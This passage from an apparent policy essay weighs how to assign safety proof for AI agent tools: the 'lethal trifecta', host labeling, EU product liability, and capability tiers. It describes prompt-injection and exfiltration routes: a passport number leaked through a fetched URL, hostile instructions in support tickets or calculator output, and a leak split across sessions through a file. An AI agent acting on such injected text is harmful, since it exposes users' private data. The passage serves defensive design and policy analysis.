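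A single tool can supply more than one part of the trifecta. An email reader gives the agent both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can send the user an email. `read_page` can send data as well as fetch it, because the agent can put the passport number from the example in the web address it requests. The number could therefore leak even without `send_email`.

The developer of `search_notes` can't certify that it is safe in such a session, because the developer doesn't know what else the user has installed or will install next month. Nobody could test every combination in advance, because the 24,135 servers in the MCP registry form about 2.3 trillion sets of three, and an agent may use more than three. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) cites research in which seemingly harmless tools formed dangerous chains.

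The host can avoid testing every combination of tools separately if it knows three facts about each tool: whether it can read private data, whether it can bring in text from strangers, and whether it can send anything out. A tool's author can supply these facts for that tool, and the host can combine them because it knows which tools are active. GitHub, OpenAI and others have proposed such labels for MCP. In the hotel example, the host would record that the session had read both an outside page and the user's notes. It would then refuse to send anything until the user had approved the message and the recipient.

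This rule would also interrupt legitimate tasks. Someone might ask the agent to compare hotels, check the dates in their notes and email the result to a friend, which requires the same three powers. The host could reduce the interruptions by allowing messages to people the user named in the request. The rule would then allow the email to the friend but still stop one to an attacker.

Chemicals can also be unsafe in combination. If two solvents damage the liver in the same way, a worker who breathes each at 60 percent of its safe limit may be over the limit for the two together. A mixture assessment factor, like the one considered for REACH, would deal with this by lowering every limit. No such factor would work for tools, because restricting a tool to half of a user's notes doesn't make the user safe if the passport number is in that half. But a host can list every tool in a session, which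 nobody can do for all the chemicals a person has been exposed to.

### Who can supply what

Six parties could carry some of the burden of proof, and each is missing something.

| Party | What it knows best | What it can test | What it gains from a wrong decision | Whether it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool author | The code | The tool, but not the tools around it | More users, if a harmful tool gets through | Companies often can, hobbyists rarely |
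| Registry or directory | Who published the tool, and complaints about it | Many tools, but not code on remote servers | A bigger catalog if it is lenient, fewer rivals if it is strict | A large company can, a volunteer project can't |
| Host application | Which tools are active together, and every call | Combinations in actual use | More features and fewer prompts, if it is lenient | Same as for directories |
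| Deploying organization | Which data and accounts are at stake | Tools in a copy of its own systems | Saved time, while its customers may suffer the harm | Usually, if it is large |
| User | What they asked for | Very little | A little convenience | Rarely |
| State | Reports from many companies | A few high-risk tools | Less blame if it is strict, since few people notice a missing tool | Yes, but budgets are slow to change |

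A tool's author should produce the basic facts about it, which might take the author an afternoon but would take anyone else much longer. A directory should then check those facts once for all its users, because the author may gain from misstating them.

The host should bear the burden of persuasion for combinations, so it should block a risky one unless there is good reason to allow it. Gaire and colleagues describe the host as the point where rules can be enforced, because every call passes through it. They report that human approval is often the only defense there, and that many vendors leave further protection to users or the companies that install their software.

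That leaves the job to users, who know best whether the agent should email a friend but are among the people least able to tell whether `send_email` contains malware. Errico and colleagues contrast this with older software, where engineers read the specifications and reviewed the security before connecting two systems. Now a product manager can connect a data warehouse, email and a customer support system without an engineer. The manager may not realize that any customer can then use a support ticket to give instructions to an agent that can read the warehouse.

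Hosts aren't ideal judges either. Their developers want to offer many tools and show few prompts, and some popular hosts are free projects with no budget for testing. A hospital that uses one of these has to check tools itself or pay someone else to. The hospital should bear this burden because it knows which records are at stake and its patients never chose the tool.

A government can't test tens of thousands of tools that keep changing, but it can make companies report what they learn. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A government can also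 decide who pays when a tool does harm.

### Paying after harm

Liability is the main alternative to requiring proof of safety before use. Anyone can publish a tool, and whoever is responsible for a harmful one compensates the victims. Harmless tools reach users without waiting for approval, and the author, who knows the code best, decides how much testing is worthwhile.

An author's incentive to test a tool depends on how many victims get compensation. In the earlier example, a harmful tool costs its user 99, and one tool in 50 is harmful. An author who expects to compensate every victim faces an average cost of 99/50, or 1.98, per user, and so has reason to pay up to that amount per user for a check that removes the danger. If only one victim in four recovers the money, the average cost falls to about 0.5. The author would skip a check that costs 1, even though it would prevent almost twice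 that much harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, even if they weren't negligent. Software counts as a product whether people download it or use it over the internet, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. So does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Manufacturers can't avoid this liability through a contract. But the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so courts may have to decide whether a skill made up only of written instructions is software.

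The directive covers only some of the harm that agent tools do.

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| `delete_file` erases family photos that have no backup | Yes |
| It erases photos that the user can restore for free | Usually not, because there is no financial loss |
| It erases files that the user also needs for work | No |
| An email tool copies private letters to a stranger | Not by itself, though privacy law may apply |
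| A payment tool sends €5,000 to a thief | No, because the loss is purely financial |

Other laws or a contract may fill these gaps, but victims can't count on it. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses.

#### Evidence and presumptions

A victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Suppose a tool called `delete_file` erases a family's photos, and its maker blames the model. If the family presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes the tool was defective.

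The court also presumes a defect if the tool obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the case is so technical that the family would face "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or its link to the damage, the family only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

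The directive therefore puts much of the burden of producing evidence on the maker once harm has occurred, while the victim keeps a lighter burden of persuasion. It also makes it less useful for a maker to skip tests in order to stay ignorant of defects. A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, but courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the maker knew.

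Liability handles changes to a tool better than a single review does. A maker remains responsible for the updates it controls and for failing to supply necessary security updates. If an attacker exploits a defect, the maker still owes the victim the same amount. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with the tool. The maker of `search_notes` can't certify every combination, but might have to pay for harm caused by an obvious one.

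Hosts face less risk of liability because a host's developer doesn't become responsible for a third party's tool merely by letting users connect it. The developer may become responsible if it authorizes the connection or presents the tool as part of its own product. A company that vets tools could therefore face more liability than one that lets users connect anything.

#### From December 9, 2026

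The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026, and the old rules apply to those that reached it before that date. Read literally, neither set covers a product launched on December 9 itself, a gap that courts will presumably resolve. A large enough update can bring an older tool under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as new.

The directive works through national laws, and not every country is ready. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary had finished its law and 13 countries had made no significant progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before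 the deadline. Victims in late countries may have to rely on older law for a while. The rules will also vary somewhat between countries. Sweden's and Finland's drafts drop the word "excessive" from the test for technical cases, which should help victims there, and Finland won't let makers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### Authors who can't be found or can't pay

Liability does little to deter an author nobody can identify. On ClawHub, a thief needed only a week-old GitHub account to publish a skill. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets victims claim from its importer or EU representative. If they can't identify any responsible company in the EU, they can claim from a distributor that fails to name one within a month. But an anonymous author of a free skill may have no importer, representative or distributor. The marketplace is liable only under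 narrow conditions, for example if it leads an average consumer to believe it supplies the product itself.

Volunteers are easier to find, but the directive exempts free and open-source software that they supply outside any business. The exemption is sensible, since few people would give away code if one bug could ruin them financially, but it leaves some victims without compensation. Errico and colleagues cite a flaw in mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads, that let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. If a volunteer's free package has such a flaw, the victim has no claim against the volunteer under the directive, although a company that builds the package into a commercial product can be liable.

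A known commercial author may not be able to pay for the damage either. Suppose a developer sells a clean-up tool to 10,000 people for €2 each, and a bug destroys €500 worth of files for each of 1,000 buyers. The developer has earned €20,000 and owes €500,000. Liability beyond what the developer can pay gives it no extra reason to be careful. Insurance would help, but an insurer would probably want to see tests before covering a risky tool, which would be a private form of default-deny.

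Some harm is hard to trace. If someone uses the stolen passport number six months later, the victim is unlikely to connect it to a hotel review. Deng and colleagues warn that failures can also spread from one agent to another and become difficult to trace. The directive's presumptions help a victim who knows which maker to sue, but not one who doesn't know a tool was involved. Hosts could make tracing easier by logging every call, but the logs would contain private data that someone has to protect.

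European politicians disagree about whether to go further. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while a prominent center-right member argued that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. That argument seems weak to offer people who have lost their files, since fining a company doesn't compensate them. But broader liability wouldn't help against developers who are anonymous or bankrupt, so someone has to check tools that can do serious harm before the harm occurs.

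### Tiers based on what a tool can do

REACH requires more data as a chemical's volume grows, partly because volume is easy to check. A host can check what powers it gives a tool, so a rule for tools could require more evidence as those powers grow, perhaps in three tiers.

| Tier | What the tool can do | Evidence before use | Limits during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Work only on what the agent passes to it, without access to files, accounts or the network | None | A sandbox |
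| Checked | Read private data, bring in outside text or make changes that the user can reverse | A verified publisher, the three facts about data and an automated test | Only the access it needs |
| Proven | Send data to others, spend money, run any command or destroy something permanently | A test by someone the author didn't choose, repeated after changes, and a company or insurer that can pay for harm | Spending or deletion caps, and approval of unusual actions |

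The host allows tools in the Open tier by default, but blocks a tool in the Proven tier if the evidence is inconclusive. It also checks the combined powers of all the tools in a session. If together they form the lethal trifecta, the host applies the Proven tier's limits to any call that could send data out, even if each tool alone belongs in a lower tier.

A calculator that runs on the user's computer belongs in the Open tier, and a student could publish one without filling in a form. But a malicious calculator could return a sentence telling the agent to search the user's email, so the host should accept only numbers from a calculator. One that runs on its author's server doesn't qualify for the Open tier, because anything the agent sends to it leaves the user's computer.

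An email reader that runs on the user's computer belongs in the Checked tier. The host lets it connect only to the mail provider, with permission to read but not to send or delete. Once the agent has opened an email, the session contains both private data and text that a stranger may have written, so anything that could send data out then needs approval. If the reader passes the mail through its author's server, the author can copy every message and the user's sandbox can't prevent it, so that version belongs in the Proven tier.

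A payment tool, like the one in Errico and colleagues' flight-booking example, belongs in the Proven tier wherever it runs. The bank should enforce a spending cap, because a malicious tool could ignore its own. Suppose the tool saves its user €1 worth of time but could lose €5,000. Under the earlier rule, the user should block it if the chance of harm is above 0.02 percent, and a chance that small would be very hard to rule out by testing. A cap of €50 raises the threshold to about 2 percent. The requirement that someone can pay also matters here, because the EU directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the company would have to accept liability for them by contract.

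### Mislabeled and split tools

A dishonest author might call a password stealer a calculator. Under this rule, the name and labels don't matter much, because the tier depends on the access the host grants. The fake calculator can't reach any passwords in the Open tier, and if it requests access to the user's files, it moves up a tier and needs evidence.

This works less well if an outside service offers only broad permissions. A mail provider might bundle permission to read email with permission to send it. The host should then classify an email reader by the permission it receives, so an honest author would need much more evidence because of the provider's design. Providers could fix this by offering narrower permissions, and hosts should make those the default. GitHub has a read-only mode for its tools, but the Model Context Protocol blog reports that only about 17 percent of users turn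 it on.

Authors might also split a tool to stay in a lower tier, much as several importers of a chemical can each stay below REACH's one-tonne threshold. A payment tool could become `choose_payee`, `set_amount` and `confirm`, but at least one of these must still have access to the bank account, and so belongs in the Proven tier. Some splitting is useful. When separate tools read and delete files, as Anthropic's directory requires, users can install the reader without proof that the deletion tool is safe.

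An attack split across sessions is harder to stop. On Monday, one tool copies the passport number into an ordinary file, `trip.txt`. On Tuesday, in a new session, another tool uploads `trip.txt` to a website. Neither session seems to combine private data with a way to send it out. To catch this, the host has to mark the file as private on Monday and still recognize the mark on Tuesday. It can do that for files it manages, but it may lose track of the data if the user opens the file in another program or a second agent copies the number into a message. To be safe, a host could treat every file of unknown origin as private, but users would then get many more approval prompts.
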